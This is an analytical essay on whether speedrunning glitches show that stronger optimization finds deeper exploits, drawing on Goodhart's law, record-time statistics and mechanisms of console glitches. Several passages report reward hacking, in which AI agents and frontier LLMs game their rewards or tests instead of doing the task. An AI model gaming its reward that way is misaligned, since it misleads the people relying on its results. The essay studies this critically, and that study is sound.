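# Limits of speedrunning as evidence that stronger optimization finds deeper exploits

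## What is speedrunning, and what is it said to show about AI?

Speedrunning is the practice of finishing a video game, or a set part of one, as fast as possible under rules agreed on by a community of players. It took shape in the 1990s, when games began to record players' times and offer targets to beat. The shooter *Doom* (1993) also let players save a run as a small file of inputs, which other people could download, replay and check. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 5.4 million runs and 2.4 million registered users on speedrun.com, the main website. Over three decades, runners have found routes through games that no developer planned, some of them very strange. Several writers on AI take these finds as a hint of how a powerful AI system would exploit whatever measure of success people gave it.

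### Runs, categories and glitches

Every run belongs to a category, which is a set of rules with its own leaderboard. *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) describes three categories that recur across many games. In any%, the runner goes from a defined starting point to a defined end, completing any amount of the game's content and using any means the leaderboard's website allows (speedrun.com bans tampering with the hardware). In 100%, the runner must complete every objective, and the community decides which objectives count. Glitchless runs exclude glitches, meaning behaviour of the game that its developers did not intend. Communities write the rules for these categories, often by poll. *Super Mario 64*, a game about collecting stars, has separate categories for 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars.

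The speedrunning community has no consensus on what counts as a glitch, as Groß and colleagues acknowledge, even though it uses the term "glitchless". They borrow a scheme from the games scholar James Newman, with examples from Nintendo's *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998). The mildest techniques only get the most out of mechanics that the developers put in the game. For example, runners spend much of the game walking backwards because Link, the hero, moves faster that way than forwards. Clipping goes further by using errors in the code to push a character through a wall. A technique called Reverse Bottle Adventure goes further still, letting runners add or remove items in Link's inventory by exploiting the identification numbers that the program assigns to items. Groß and colleagues count clipping and inventory manipulation as glitches, but not backwards walking.

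The scheme gives a rough idea of an exploit's depth, meaning how far it departs from intended use. The extreme case is arbitrary code execution, in which a player's inputs make the console run instructions the player has supplied. In a *Super Mario World* run described by Cook and colleagues, the player uses movements exact to the pixel and the frame to write code into the console's memory and then execute it.

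That run is a tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS. Its author enters the inputs frame by frame in an emulator (software that imitates the console), returning to saved states as needed, and software then replays the finished sequence. A human runner can equal the best TAS but cannot stay ahead of it, because anyone could copy the human's inputs into a new TAS. Cook and colleagues stress that people build these runs by hand, without AI search, though the name may suggest otherwise. The labour can be immense. In *Tool-assisted speedrunning*, a Cold Takes blog post, Holden Karnofsky quotes the maker of a *Mega Man 2* run who was stuck on one stage for a year. The finished run was 28.21 seconds faster than its predecessor.

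A single glitch can let a player skip most of a game. In *Ocarina of Time*, the player normally clears a series of dungeons, grows from a child into an adult, and then confronts the villain Ganon in his castle. Kotaku's *After 14 Years, Ocarina of Time Can Now be Beaten* describes this taking days, even on a repeat visit with a written guide. In April 2012 a runner called ZeldaFreakGlitcha did it in 23 minutes, as Engadget's *New Zelda* (2012) reported. He defeated Queen Gohma, the boss of the first dungeon, and activated the warp gate that this makes available, but did not travel through it. The game then placed Link, the player's character, in Ganon's castle while he was still a child. The warp bypasses adulthood, magic, a medallion, a song and, in Kotaku's words, "pretty much everything else". By July TASVideos (2012), an archive of tool-assisted runs, had published one that warped from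 the first dungeon to the castle and landed the last hit on Ganon in under 20 minutes. By then the game had been on sale for fourteen years and millions of people had played it.

### Goals, proxies and Goodhart's law

People often cannot measure the outcome they want, so they reward something measurable that usually goes along with it. For example, a teacher who wants pupils to learn marks their homework. Learning is the goal and the mark is the proxy. A pupil who copies from a friend gets the mark without the learning, an example Google DeepMind (2020) used to introduce the problem in AI. Goodhart's law is the general observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. As long as nobody aims at the proxy, most high scores come from doing well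 at the goal, and the two rise and fall together. When somebody selects for the score itself, every other way of raising it works just as well, and a search for high scores will find those ways too. Proxy divergence is the gap that then opens between the score and the goal.

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward or test instead of doing the task. In an early and much-cited case, described in *Faulty reward functions*, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing video game by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward was the game's score. The agent drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course, and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. OpenAI added that imperfect proxies for a goal often work well, which is easy to forget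 when reading collections of failures.

### The argument from glitches to AI

In a short note on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, Jay Bailey wrote that speedrunners tend to break games completely, and that their more convoluted glitches are a good way to build intuition for high optimization pressure. He meant the kind of pressure that even a relatively weak AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the breadth of human abilities) might exert. He recommended two videos. One is a tool-assisted run of *Super Mario 64* whose maker uses quirks of the code to finish with fewer presses of the A button, which makes Mario jump. Bailey suspected that the maker knows the code better than its developers do. (Karnofsky describes a well-known run of this type, in which the player builds up speed for twelve hours to clear a level with "0.5" presses.) The other video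 is about a glitch that depends on hardware outside the game and makes a further glitch more reliable. Bailey offered it as a sign of how much there is to attack.

Bailey was writing for readers who understand the idea of AGI but underrate the difference between "bug-free" and secure. He calls a program bug-free if it has no bugs during normal operation, and secure if it has none even when somebody deliberately pushes it into narrow states chosen to produce them. *Ocarina of Time* was close enough to bug-free for most of the people who bought it, but it was never secure. Testing a program under ordinary use can establish that it is bug-free, but tells you little about whether it is secure. This part of the note seems right, and it does not depend on any view about AGI. One commenter objected to the wider comparison, arguing that glitches rely on knowledge from outside the game.

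Other writers have used speedrunning to make somewhat different points. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website, groups it with hacking and social engineering. In each, a person ignores the surface that a system presents and treats it as a collection of parts that can be made to do things nobody intended. If that is right, games are only one place where a general habit of mind is useful, and the comparison with AI gains some support. In a discussion among effective altruists about how to picture an AI that thinks and acts much faster than people, one participant called speedrunning a useful intuition pump (an example meant to make a conclusion easier to grasp) for AI acting in the real world. The participant was referring to the skill ceiling (how far performance can go beyond what ordinary players imagine). A flawless run without glitches would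 illustrate that equally well, so the remark gives little support to an argument about exploits.

*Speedrun ruiner research idea*, a forum post, draws the closest parallel to AI training. It proposes software that would detect and block glitches in any game's memory without blocking clever but fair play. The post argues that such a tool would probably also protect the simulated environments in which developers train AI systems, since both tasks require distinguishing a player who played very well from one who broke the game. It gives a 50% chance that the methods would transfer well to modern AI training, and expects the analogy to fail for a vastly superhuman system.

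None of these sources lays out the reasoning in full. A complete version would go roughly like this:

1. A released game is a complicated system that works in ordinary play.
2. Runners who search it for faster times find exploits that ordinary play did not reveal, and some of these let them finish while skipping most of what the developers built.
3. As the search gets stronger, through more attempts, better tools or better reasoning, the exploits get deeper.
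4. The cause is general. Complicated systems have unintended behaviour and strong search finds it, whether the system is a game or a reward.
5. AI systems that people train or instruct to maximize a proxy are searching in the relevant sense, and future ones will search far more strongly than any speedrunner.
6. Future AI systems will therefore find much deeper exploits in their proxies, and drive them far from the goals they stand for.

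Bailey's note commits him to the first two premises and to some form of the fourth. He does not compare early glitches with late ones, which premise 3 requires, and he does not assert the conclusion in anything like this form. He was recommending videos that build an intuition. The longer argument still deserves attention because a reader would have to accept it to treat speedruns as evidence about powerful AI. Most of the difficulty is in premise 4, since games differ from the AI case in several ways that could matter. A released game is fixed, deterministic and bounded, and people search for its glitches deliberately and collectively while the game mostly stays unpatched.

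### Developer, proxy and runner

The argument treats the developer's intended play as the goal, reaching the credits quickly as the proxy, and the runner as the optimizer. At first glance, the analogy fits well. Among ordinary players, someone who finishes *Ocarina of Time* sooner has probably solved its puzzles and won its fights more ably, so time is a fair measure of how well a person plays the game as designed. The 2012 warp made time a poor measure of this, because it let a runner finish in 23 minutes while skipping nearly everything the developers meant the player to do.

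The roles fit less well when we ask whose goal is being pursued. A teacher marks homework because she wants pupils to learn, so she loses something when a pupil copies. Speedrunners chose speed for themselves; Nintendo did not ask them to finish quickly in the hope that this would produce intended play. An any% runner wants a low time for its own sake. Runners also deceive nobody. They post footage for others to check, and Cook and colleagues note that studios invite them to test games and increasingly build in timers for their use. A speedrun shows a large gap between what a system's makers intended and what a determined user can make it do. To call that gap proxy divergence, we have to imagine a developer who was relying on fast times to produce intended play. A community that would rather watch something closer to the intended game can create a glitchless category.

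It is also hard to tell how designers meant a game to be played. Groß and colleagues quote Newman's remark that designers' intent is "difficult to assert", and backwards walking is an example. The developers made Link faster in reverse, but presumably did not expect players to cross a kingdom that way. Whether a small departure goes against their intent is therefore a matter of judgment. There is little doubt that the warp to Ganon's castle was unintended.

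Whether an exploit is bad depends on the goal behind the measure. Karnofsky saw speedrunning as a metaphor for science, in which people search obsessively for odd edge cases in the laws of physics, with results that include nuclear power and space exploration. His example involves the same search and surprise as the AI argument, but no designer is disappointed by the result. An exploit in a reward matters because somebody wanted what the reward stood for, and speedruns provide no evidence about how often exploits will matter in this way or how much people will lose.

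### Three claims that need different evidence

People who cite speedruns in discussions of AI may be making any of three claims. The existence claim is that systems which work in ordinary use contain exploits that ordinary use does not reveal. The trend claim is that more optimization power finds deeper exploits. The extrapolation claim is that AI far stronger than today's will open much larger gaps between proxies and goals.

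Examples can show that such exploits exist, as the *Ocarina of Time* warp does for one game. Showing that they are common would require a sample of systems chosen without knowing how the search turned out, including games where people searched hard and found little of use. Glitch videos are a poor sample because people share the games that broke. By 2020, Google DeepMind had collected around 60 cases in which an AI agent met its stated objective without doing what the designer wanted. These cases show that the claim applies beyond games, but not how often such behavior occurs, since nobody counted the training runs without it.

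Testing the trend claim requires holding the system constant, varying the strength of the search, and grading the exploits for depth by some standard other than finishing time. *Ocarina of Time* offers a suggestive comparison. The 2012 warp gave a run of 23 minutes, and in February 2020 a runner called Lozoots used a newer glitch to finish in under ten, as Nintendo Life's *Speedrunner beats Zelda* (2020) reported. But a shorter time doesn't necessarily mean a deeper exploit, and the eight years between the runs are a crude measure of effort. The matching test in AI would give systems of different strength the same tasks and scoring. Reports from training are less controlled. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* records that both OpenAI and Anthropic saw reward hacking in then-recent reinforcement learning runs, and predicts that training at larger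 scale, and on tasks where a model acts on its own over many steps, will make it worse. This fits the trend claim, but the sightings could also be explained by newer tasks leaving more openings for exploits.

Even a well-measured trend would not be enough to support the extrapolation claim. One would need to know how the gap between proxy and goal, rather than the depth of the exploit, changes with optimization power in AI systems, over a range wide enough to show whether the curve bends. One would also need a reason to expect the relationship to continue past the strongest system anyone has measured. Speedrunning covers only a narrow part of that range. Its strongest optimizers are groups of skilled people with good tools, whom Bailey himself described as "slightly superhuman", meaning that together they could do what no single person could.

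## What do the record times show about continued searching?

A direct test of whether stronger optimization finds deeper exploits would require grading speedrunning glitches by depth across many games, and no one seems to have done this. The closest available evidence is the history of world records. Speedrun.com lists the date and length of each record run, so researchers can see how record times change as people keep searching the same game for years.

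In an early study, *Analysis of World Records in Speedrunning* (2021), Jaime Sevilla collected 1,462 runs from 22 categories of 15 games. He argued that such data could help with understanding scientific discovery and AI alignment. In most categories, the improvements got smaller over time. In some, they shrank until what he presumed was a sudden discovery, after which times fell quickly and then the improvements shrank again. Simple linear extrapolation did no better than guessing that the record would stay the same. In the discussion under the post, he tried counting records instead of days, and this did beat the guess. He concluded that the date is a bad predictor and that the number of attempted runs probably matters more.

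### How the improvements shrink

Sevilla then worked with Ege Erdil on a larger study, *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023). It covered every category with at least 50 world records among the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com, a total of 25 categories and 1,731 records up to October 2022.

They number the records in each category and write R(t) for the time of record number t. They measure an improvement by the logarithm of the ratio between one record and the next. For small improvements this is almost the same as the fraction of time saved. Their model, slightly rearranged, is:

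log( R(t) / R(t+1) ) = A × t^β × e^ε

A is the typical size of the first improvement, β determines how fast improvements shrink as records accumulate, and ε is random scatter. (The paper reports α, the logarithm of A.) Each category has its own α and β, but the model assumes these come from distributions common to all categories. The estimates for a category with few records can therefore use data from the others.

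When Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first 50 records in each category, the average α was −2.484 and the average β was −0.934. Raising e to the power −2.484 gives 0.083, so the typical first improvement takes about 8% off the record. Multiplying 0.083 by 10^−0.934, which is about 0.12, gives 1% for the tenth improvement, and the same calculation gives 0.2% for the fiftieth. If the record stood at one hour each time, the first improvement would save about five minutes, the tenth 35 seconds and the fiftieth 8 seconds. On the fitted curve, the first nine of the 49 improvements between the first record and the fiftieth make up 60% of the progress on the log scale.

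A commenter on Sevilla's post had warned that any plot of record times in seconds must eventually show diminishing returns. If the record falls from 60 seconds to 15, no later improvement can save more than 15. Erdil and Sevilla avoid this problem by using ratios, so a fall from 15 seconds to 3 (a factor of 5) would count as a bigger improvement than the fall from 60 to 15 (a factor of 4). Ratios don't have to shrink as the record falls, so the decline they found is real.

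The model is also useful for forecasting. When fitted to only the first ten records in each category, it predicted the 1,481 improvements that followed with an average error of 0.59 percentage points, against 0.77 for a forecast of no improvement. Its advantage was much smaller on a measure that gives more weight to large errors, at 3.20% against 3.33%. A few very large improvements dominate that measure, and none of the methods tested predicted them well.

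The variable t in the model counts records, not hours of searching. We can therefore use the fit to estimate how much the next record is likely to take off, if someone sets one, but not how much another thousand hours of searching would achieve. That would also require data on effort, because the number of attempts can grow even when the gaps between records stay steady.

### Would the times ever stop falling?

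The value of β decides whether the model has a floor, meaning a time that the records approach but never pass. Total progress is the sum of all the improvements, and an endless sum of shrinking terms stays finite only if the terms shrink fast enough. For example, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on never exceeds 1.65, while 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes any number. If β is below −1, the improvements shrink fast enough for the total to stay finite, and the records approach R(1) × exp(A / (β + 1)), which is a positive time. If β is −1 or above, the total grows without limit and the records fall towards zero.

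The estimate of −0.934 implies no floor, but its 95% confidence interval, from −1.011 to −0.858, includes values below −1, which would imply one. Erdil and Sevilla also estimate that β varies across categories with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so roughly a quarter of categories would have a β below −1 even if the average were exactly right. They conclude that they can't say with confidence from their data whether the typical speedrun has a floor.

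At these values, the model describes a very slow decline whether or not the record has a floor, so the distinction would make little practical difference. If we take the fitted numbers at face value and allow for the scatter, which makes the average improvement about 1.8 times as large as the typical one, the record would halve after about 40 improvements but take more than 30,000 to fall to a tenth of its starting value. The categories in the dataset have about 70 records each. If β were −1.011 and A stayed the same, there would be a floor, but it would be less than a thousandth of the first record.

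Real games have a minimum completion time, because even a perfect run takes some number of frames. A power law that heads towards zero must therefore fail at some point, and a good fit over fifty records does not show where. Finding the minimum directly is also difficult. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on nine games, notes that a faster run proves the old record was not the best possible, but that there is no equally simple way to prove a record unbeatable. Someone would have to prove that no run can take fewer frames, or search everything the game can do.

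The fit also changes with the number of records included. Using only the first ten records, Erdil and Sevilla got an average β of −1.297, with an interval from −1.514 to −1.081. The whole interval is below −1, which on its own suggests that times were heading for a floor. The early fit implies a typical improvement of about 0.08% at the fiftieth record, but the longer fit gives 0.2%, more than twice as much. This could mean that continued searching sustains progress by finding new techniques, which would mildly support the trend claim. A more mundane explanation is that the first few records are unrepresentative. Sevilla said in 2021 that early data in a category are unreliable because they mostly reflect whoever first thought of submitting a run. A steep drop from a poor first time would make improvements appear to shrink faster than they really did.

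Erdil and Sevilla applied a similar model to machine learning benchmarks, using results up to November 2021. They found a β of about −0.57, well above −1, and took this as a sign that the benchmarks were still far from their limits. They had at most 13 improvements for any one benchmark and could not tell a power law from an exponential decline. The paper's two sets of results do not show that AI systems will find exploits faster than speedrunners do, because the benchmark scores measure test performance and Erdil and Sevilla did not examine whether any system did well by exploiting a flaw. The comparison does suggest that the rate of decline differs between fields. *On the Records* (2017), by a group of postdoctoral researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, also compared record histories, from sports, games, biological evolution and technology. It found that sports and games improved slowest,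 while records in technology tended to accelerate. A curve measured on games is therefore a poor guide to how fast anything else will improve.

### Sudden jumps

The averages leave out the occasional breakthroughs that people who write about AI find so striking in speedrunning. The model allows for them through its scatter term. The residuals (the differences between the actual improvements and the fitted curve) have a standard deviation of about 1 on the log scale. A 95% interval is about four standard deviations wide, so its top is e^4, or about 55, times its bottom. When the typical improvement is 1%, the interval runs from roughly 0.14% to 7.4%, which on a 30-minute record is two and a half seconds to more than two minutes. About one improvement in forty should be larger still.

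The model allows for a big jump late in a game's history, but jump sizes vary randomly around a curve that keeps falling. A jump at the top of the range is about 7.4% at the tenth record and about 1.6% at the fiftieth. Runners would need more and more luck for jumps to stay the same size.

Some series also contain what Erdil and Sevilla call trend breaks, where slow progress suddenly becomes fast and stays fast for a while. One would expect this pattern when somebody finds a deep new glitch and runners spend the following months learning to use it. Only a few of the 25 categories show a break, and none clearly shows two. Erdil and Sevilla identified the breaks by eye and had too few to test a theory about when breaks happen. They also tried hidden Markov models, which treat a series as moving between unobserved states such as slow and fast progress, but these did no better than the simple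 regression.

Sevilla's 2021 post gives a somewhat different impression because it describes successive cascades of improvement in some categories. The two datasets overlap but are not the same, and people can disagree when they judge a curve by eye. I put more weight on the later study, which had longer series and looked specifically for repeated breaks.

Most of the series look like a long run of refinements with at most one big change. This doesn't fit well with a common picture of speedrunning, in which a community keeps finding deeper glitches in a game. If that were typical of popular games, and if each deeper glitch saved a large share of the remaining time, many of the series should show several big changes. Glitches may still have become deeper while saving less and less time. The records neither support that possibility nor rule it out.

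The way communities organize their categories may hide some breaks. Groß and colleagues note that a new glitch sometimes trivializes a game's speedrun. When runners respond by moving the glitch into its own category, the old category's record times don't reflect it. For example, a trick that lets a player finish *Super Mario 64* with no stars does not lower the 70-star record. The data therefore probably show fewer breaks than there were major discoveries.

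Other kinds of collective search also consist mostly of refinements. Miu, Gulley and colleagues studied 14 years of programming contests in which entrants could copy and modify each other's programs (*Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, 2018). They counted 16 successful tweaks of the current best entry for every successful leap to something new. Yin and Wang examined 6.8 million solutions to 6,700 tasks in nine fields, from superconductors to Formula 1, though not speedrunning (*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, 2026). Unlike Erdil and Sevilla, they had data on failed attempts as well as records. They found long periods without a record, broken by bursts of records in quick succession.

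Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which each attempt either replaces every component of a solution at random (a radical reset) or refines one component of the current best. Over n attempts, refinements produce records in proportion to n / log n, but resets only in proportion to log n. For 10,000 attempts, those two quantities are about 1,100 and 9. If speedrunning works similarly, a category could have a hundred records with only a handful of real discoveries among them, and a long list of records would be weak evidence that exploits were getting deeper.

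### What goes into a record time

A runner can lower a record in at least three ways: by using a new glitch, taking a better route through the game, or playing the same route more cleanly. Only the first has much bearing on the claim that stronger optimization finds deeper exploits. Routing matters in every category, including those that ban glitches, because the order of a player's actions affects the total time. Cleaner play alone can account for many records. Kotaku Australia reported that the top two human runs of *Super Mario Bros.* were only a couple of hundred milliseconds apart.

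Record times also don't reliably show when players discovered a glitch. Cook and colleagues point out that players often discover glitches by accident and see no use for them at first. Runners considered many *Super Mario Bros.* tricks possible only in tool-assisted runs, until some of them became possible by hand because players improved or someone found an easier method. In such cases the record falls years after the discovery, and the series of human records shows when people became able to perform the trick.

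The sizes of the improvements alone give us no reason to think that discovery was involved. Erdil and Sevilla show that when β equals −1, the sizes match what one would get by repeatedly drawing attempts from a single fixed distribution, provided the logarithms of the times follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard curve in the statistics of extreme values. The estimated β is close to −1. In such a process nobody learns or discovers anything, and records fall only because somebody occasionally has an unusually good run. The spacing of the records does count against pure repetition, since the gaps would then grow far faster than they do. But more players, more practice or better routes could explain this as easily as deeper glitches.

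An experiment in *SpeedrunBench* shows that times can fall sharply for reasons with no obvious connection to the depth of the exploits found. Fujinuma and colleagues gave several AI models the same slow but successful 9,498-frame run of a level in SuperTux, an open-source platform game, and asked them to improve it over 200 turns. When the models could test only one edited version per turn, four of them reduced the time to between 8,887 and 9,428 frames. When they could test up to 200 versions per turn, the same four reduced it to between 1,847 and 2,228 frames, and the best time was within 7% of the human record.

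This comparison is much better controlled than anything in the human records, because the game, the starting point and the models were the same and only the amount of testing changed. It is good evidence that more search produces better scores. But the starting run was very slow, and a model could presumably save thousands of frames just by avoiding needless delays. The results are in frames, and the tricks behind them were not graded. To support the trend claim, someone would have to check whether the fast runs used stranger behaviour of the game than the slow ones did.

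### Which games get counted

Erdil and Sevilla's rule for choosing categories makes their data a poor guide to how often continued searching leads to faster times. A category with 50 records is by definition one in which people kept finding improvements, and categories where runners searched hard, found little and gave up are missing. The rule was sensible for their purpose, since three records are too few for fitting a curve.

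They did check a larger set of 53 categories from the 1,000 most popular games, and report that the results barely changed. This check includes less popular games but still requires 50 records per category. That requirement is strict. Even if each of the 1,000 games had only one category, only about one category in nineteen would have qualified. Many of the others probably fell short because few people ran them, so we can't treat them all as failed searches, and we don't know how many were.

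The rule may also exclude some deep exploits. If runners discover early that a single trick lets them finish a game in two minutes, there may be little left to improve, and the category may never reach 50 records. The sample favours games whose record times fell gradually over those whose times barely fell or fell almost all at once, so it is hard to say whether the typical β would be higher or lower in a fair sample.

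Famous glitches are much more heavily selected, because we learn about them mainly from videos of games that broke. Researchers sometimes find their topics in the same videos. For example, *Innovation in video game speedruns*, a project by Artjoms Šeļa and three researchers of cultural evolution, took much of its inspiration from a popular video series on the history of world records.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much such selection matters. Suppose continued searching finds a late, deep glitch in either 60% of games or 20%, and we start out thinking the two rates equally likely. Then we learn about five games, all of which have such a glitch. How confident should we now be that the rate is 60%?

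If somebody picked the five games at random, each is three times as likely to have a deep glitch in the first case as in the second. Finding one in all five multiplies the odds of the first case by 3^5, or 243, and we should be 99.6% confident in it. Now suppose that we hear about every game with a deep glitch but only one in ten of the games without. Then 94% of the games we hear about would have one in the first case, and 71% in the second. The ratio is only 1.3, so after five games we should be about 80% confident. If we only ever hear about games with a deep glitch, all five would have one in either case, so we can't learn from them which case is true.

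| How we come to hear of the five games | Share with a deep glitch, if these are common | Share with a deep glitch, if these are rare | Confidence that they are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 60% | 20% | 99.6% |
| All that broke, and a tenth of the rest | 94% | 71% | 80% |
| Only those that broke | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last case, fifty videos would leave us at 50%, just as five would. We would need to know how many games people searched with similar effort, including those where they found no deep glitch. A single randomly chosen game with no deep glitch would be stronger evidence than all fifty videos, because that result is twice as likely if deep glitches are rare.

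Selection bias doesn't undermine the claim that search sometimes finds deeper exploits, since an example supports that claim however we came to hear of it. The bias fully affects the claim that search usually finds them, because that claim is about frequency. It partly affects Erdil and Sevilla's finding that improvements shrink. Their rule selects for many improvements, regardless of size, so it may have biased the rate of decline but is unlikely to have created the decline.

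### Could tool-assisted runs separate discovery from skill?

A commenter on Sevilla's 2021 post suggested using tool-assisted records to remove at least one of these problems. Human records depend on discoveries but are, in the commenter's phrase, "chained to execution". A tool-assisted run doesn't depend on a player's dexterity, so a fall in that record should reflect something its makers worked out. Sevilla agreed, and had already listed a dataset of tool-assisted records among his possible next steps. No later study seems to have followed this up. Erdil and Sevilla used only human records in 2023, and Šeļa described his own project as mostly finished but "in a bit of a limbo".

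A researcher could use the records on TASVideos to study whether continued searching finds deeper glitches. The site lists 4,275 current runs and 6,909 in total, so faster runs have replaced more than 2,600. According to *The Gold Split #18*, an article on speedrun.com, TASVideos keeps a page for each superseded run, with its history and detailed explanations. The researcher could read these pages, sort the improvements into new glitches, new routes and more precise inputs, and then grade the new glitches for depth without looking at how much time they saved.

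That last step would be essential, because time saved is a bad measure of novelty even when execution is perfect. One tool-assisted run of *Super Mario Bros. 3* beat an eight-year-old record by only 40 frames, less than a second. Yet TASVideos says that several parts of it look noticeably different from the earlier run, and a plot of record times would show almost none of that work.

TASVideos also publishes a rough measure of effort, which the human leaderboards lack. Each run lists its rerecords, the number of times its maker went back to a saved state and tried again. The average for a current run is 210,886. A researcher could use these counts to study how much extra searching went into each new glitch, which is close to what the trend claim is about. However, a 76-second run of the game *Sprilo* has more than 157,000 rerecords per frame, or about 700 million altogether. That is too many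 to do by hand, so a program must have been trying the inputs. This one run would account for about four-fifths of the total behind the site's average. Any study would have to separate runs like this from those in which a person made each attempt.

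## Do exploits run out in a game of limited size?

An old console game is a finite system, so its exploits must eventually run out. Set Side B's *Kosmic Shows off Obscure Super Mario Bros. Quirks* puts the size of *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) at 40 kilobytes. The console it ran on, the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), has 2,048 bytes of working memory, according to Trash World News' *Subpar Mario Bros*. Those bytes hold 16,384 bits, so they can be in 2^16,384 states, or about 10^4,932. The player's choices are also finite, since the controller's eight buttons give 256 combinations in each frame (about a sixtieth of a second).

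Because the game has finitely many states, it has a shortest possible run, whatever the curves fitted to record times imply about a minimum time. If the console always responds the same way to the same inputs, the fastest run never passes through the same state twice, because a player could cut everything between the two visits and finish sooner. The fastest run therefore can't take more frames than there are states, and only finitely many runs are that short.

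This guarantee is not much use in practice, because the number of states grows exponentially with memory, as Fujinuma and colleagues note, and nobody could check 10^4,932 of them. They also cite a proof that completing *Super Mario Bros.* is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method stays fast in every case as the levels get bigger. But that proof concerns levels of any size, so it doesn't establish how hard it would be to find the fastest run through the levels Nintendo released. A finite machine still limits how deep an exploit can go, and players have reached that limit in several games.

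### Five levels of depth

Exploits can be graded by how much of the program they let the player control. The mildest, such as the wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.*, affect only movement. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) analyses 237 known glitches in four Mario games, including this one. In each frame, the program moves Mario, then corrects his position if he has ended up inside something. When Mario hits a wall, he is therefore briefly inside it with a brick under his foot, and if the player presses jump in that frame, he can jump again in mid-air.

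Passing through walls lets the player into places that should still be closed. In *Super Mario 64*, Mario can pick up a rabbit called MIPS and stand with his back against a locked door. The program checks that he is within bounds while he holds the rabbit. When he puts it down, the program shifts him back a few pixels without checking again, which can put him on the other side of the door. The wall jump also comes from a mistake about the order in which the program does things, but it gives the player an extra jump rather than access to a locked part of the castle.

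A wrong warp sends the player somewhere the entrance should not lead. The classic case is the Minus World in *Super Mario Bros.* (Axios, *The Super Mario "glitch" that started it all*, 2025). Mario passes through a brick wall in World 1-2 and enters a pipe in the hidden warp zone before the game has set the pipe's proper destination. He arrives in a level labelled "World -1".

With memory corruption, the player changes stored values that no ordinary action should touch. *Pokémon Plays Twitch* (Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter) describes doing this in *Pokémon Red* by resetting the console partway through saving. The game protects most values in a save file with a checksum (a number that reveals whether the data have changed), but it doesn't protect the count of the player's Pokémon. The interrupted save left that count at 255. The menu then let the player swap entries far beyond the end of the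 real list, which scrambled other data in that part of memory. One swap also gave the player 255 items.

The deepest level is arbitrary code execution, where the player supplies the instructions the game runs. The levels rank exploits by how much control they give the player, which can differ from how useful they are. For example, the *Ocarina of Time* warp skipped nearly the whole game without giving the player any control over the program's code.

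### How button presses become code

A console's processor reads a number from memory, carries it out as an instruction, and moves on to the next. In these machines nothing marks a number as an instruction or as something else, such as a score or a position. If the processor goes to the wrong address, it will try to execute whatever it finds there. A tool-assisted run of *Super Mario World* by a player called Masterjun uses this to reach the credits from an early level. His account on TASVideos gives the steps:

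1. Mario rides a dinosaur, Yoshi, who catches objects with his tongue and eats them. When Yoshi eats something that the program has labelled a power-up, the program applies its effect to Mario. By mistake, an enemy called a Chuck has this label. Normally this doesn't matter, because Yoshi's tongue passes straight through Chucks.
2. Mario touches a coin at the same moment as Yoshi's tongue catches it. The coin disappears, but the program still has a record that the tongue is holding the object in a certain slot. A Chuck then appears in that slot, which puts it on the tongue.
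3. Yoshi eats the Chuck. The program looks up what this power-up should do, but the developers never wrote an entry for it. The lookup produces a meaningless address and the processor jumps there.
4. No memory chip is connected at that address. The processor picks up the last value left on the wires, which happens to be 1, and executes it. What happens next depends partly on the buttons pressed just before, and Masterjun has chosen them so that the processor ends up at the addresses where the console stores the current state of the controllers.
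5. Each button is one bit, so a set of pressed buttons is also a number, and the processor executes it. Over five frames, the buttons on four controllers spell out a short program. Part of it makes the processor wait for the next frame and then jump back to read the new buttons. The rest changes the number that tells the game which mode it is in, and the credits begin.

No person could press those buttons in time, so human runners use a slower method. They leave shells and other objects at exact positions in the level, and the processor executes the positions as code. freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015) describes a player finishing the game this way in six minutes, and says another had just done it in under two. By 2020 the record for finishing without completing a level was 41 seconds, according to Forward and colleagues' list.

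These runs got faster, but their exploits did not get deeper. Once players can make the console execute any instructions they like, there is nothing further in it to take over, and later runs can only reach that point sooner. A *Super Mario Bros. 3* run on TASVideos now reaches it in slightly more than a fifth of a second. In such a game, exploit depth cannot increase past this point, however much stronger the search becomes.

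How far exploits can go depends on what the machine is connected to. Cecil and colleagues played *Pokémon Red* through an adapter that runs Game Boy games on a Super Nintendo, with a computer attached to the controller port. After taking over the Game Boy game, they broke into the Super Nintendo's own memory and used it to display messages from a live internet chat. They used each crude loader to write a faster one, going from a few bytes per minute to 3,840 per second. But they could reach the chat only because they had plugged in a computer to supply it.

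### The last two frames of *Super Mario Bros.*

*Super Mario Bros.* is probably the best example of a game whose record can barely be improved. On 31 October 2026, a runner called Niftski finished it in 4 minutes 54.299 seconds, which still appears to be the record. GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros speedrunner accidentally sets a world record* reports that this was two frames short of the community's goal of tying the best tool-assisted run, at 4:54.265.

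*Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection* (Walker, 2026) reports that LeKukie set a record of 4:54.365 on 2 June 2026, six frames from the goal. Niftski cut the gap to four frames on 14 August and to two on 31 October. Each cut took about 0.01% off the record.

The remaining competition is in the last level, 8-4. The game starts a new level only every 21 frames, or 0.35 seconds, so a runner who finishes a level slightly early just waits, and gains time only by finishing early enough to catch the previous interval. The Japanese speedrunning site まみむめRTA, in *人類限界へあと0.03秒！* (2026), explains that many top runners can now match the tool-assisted run up to the end of level 8-3, and that single frames count only in 8-4.

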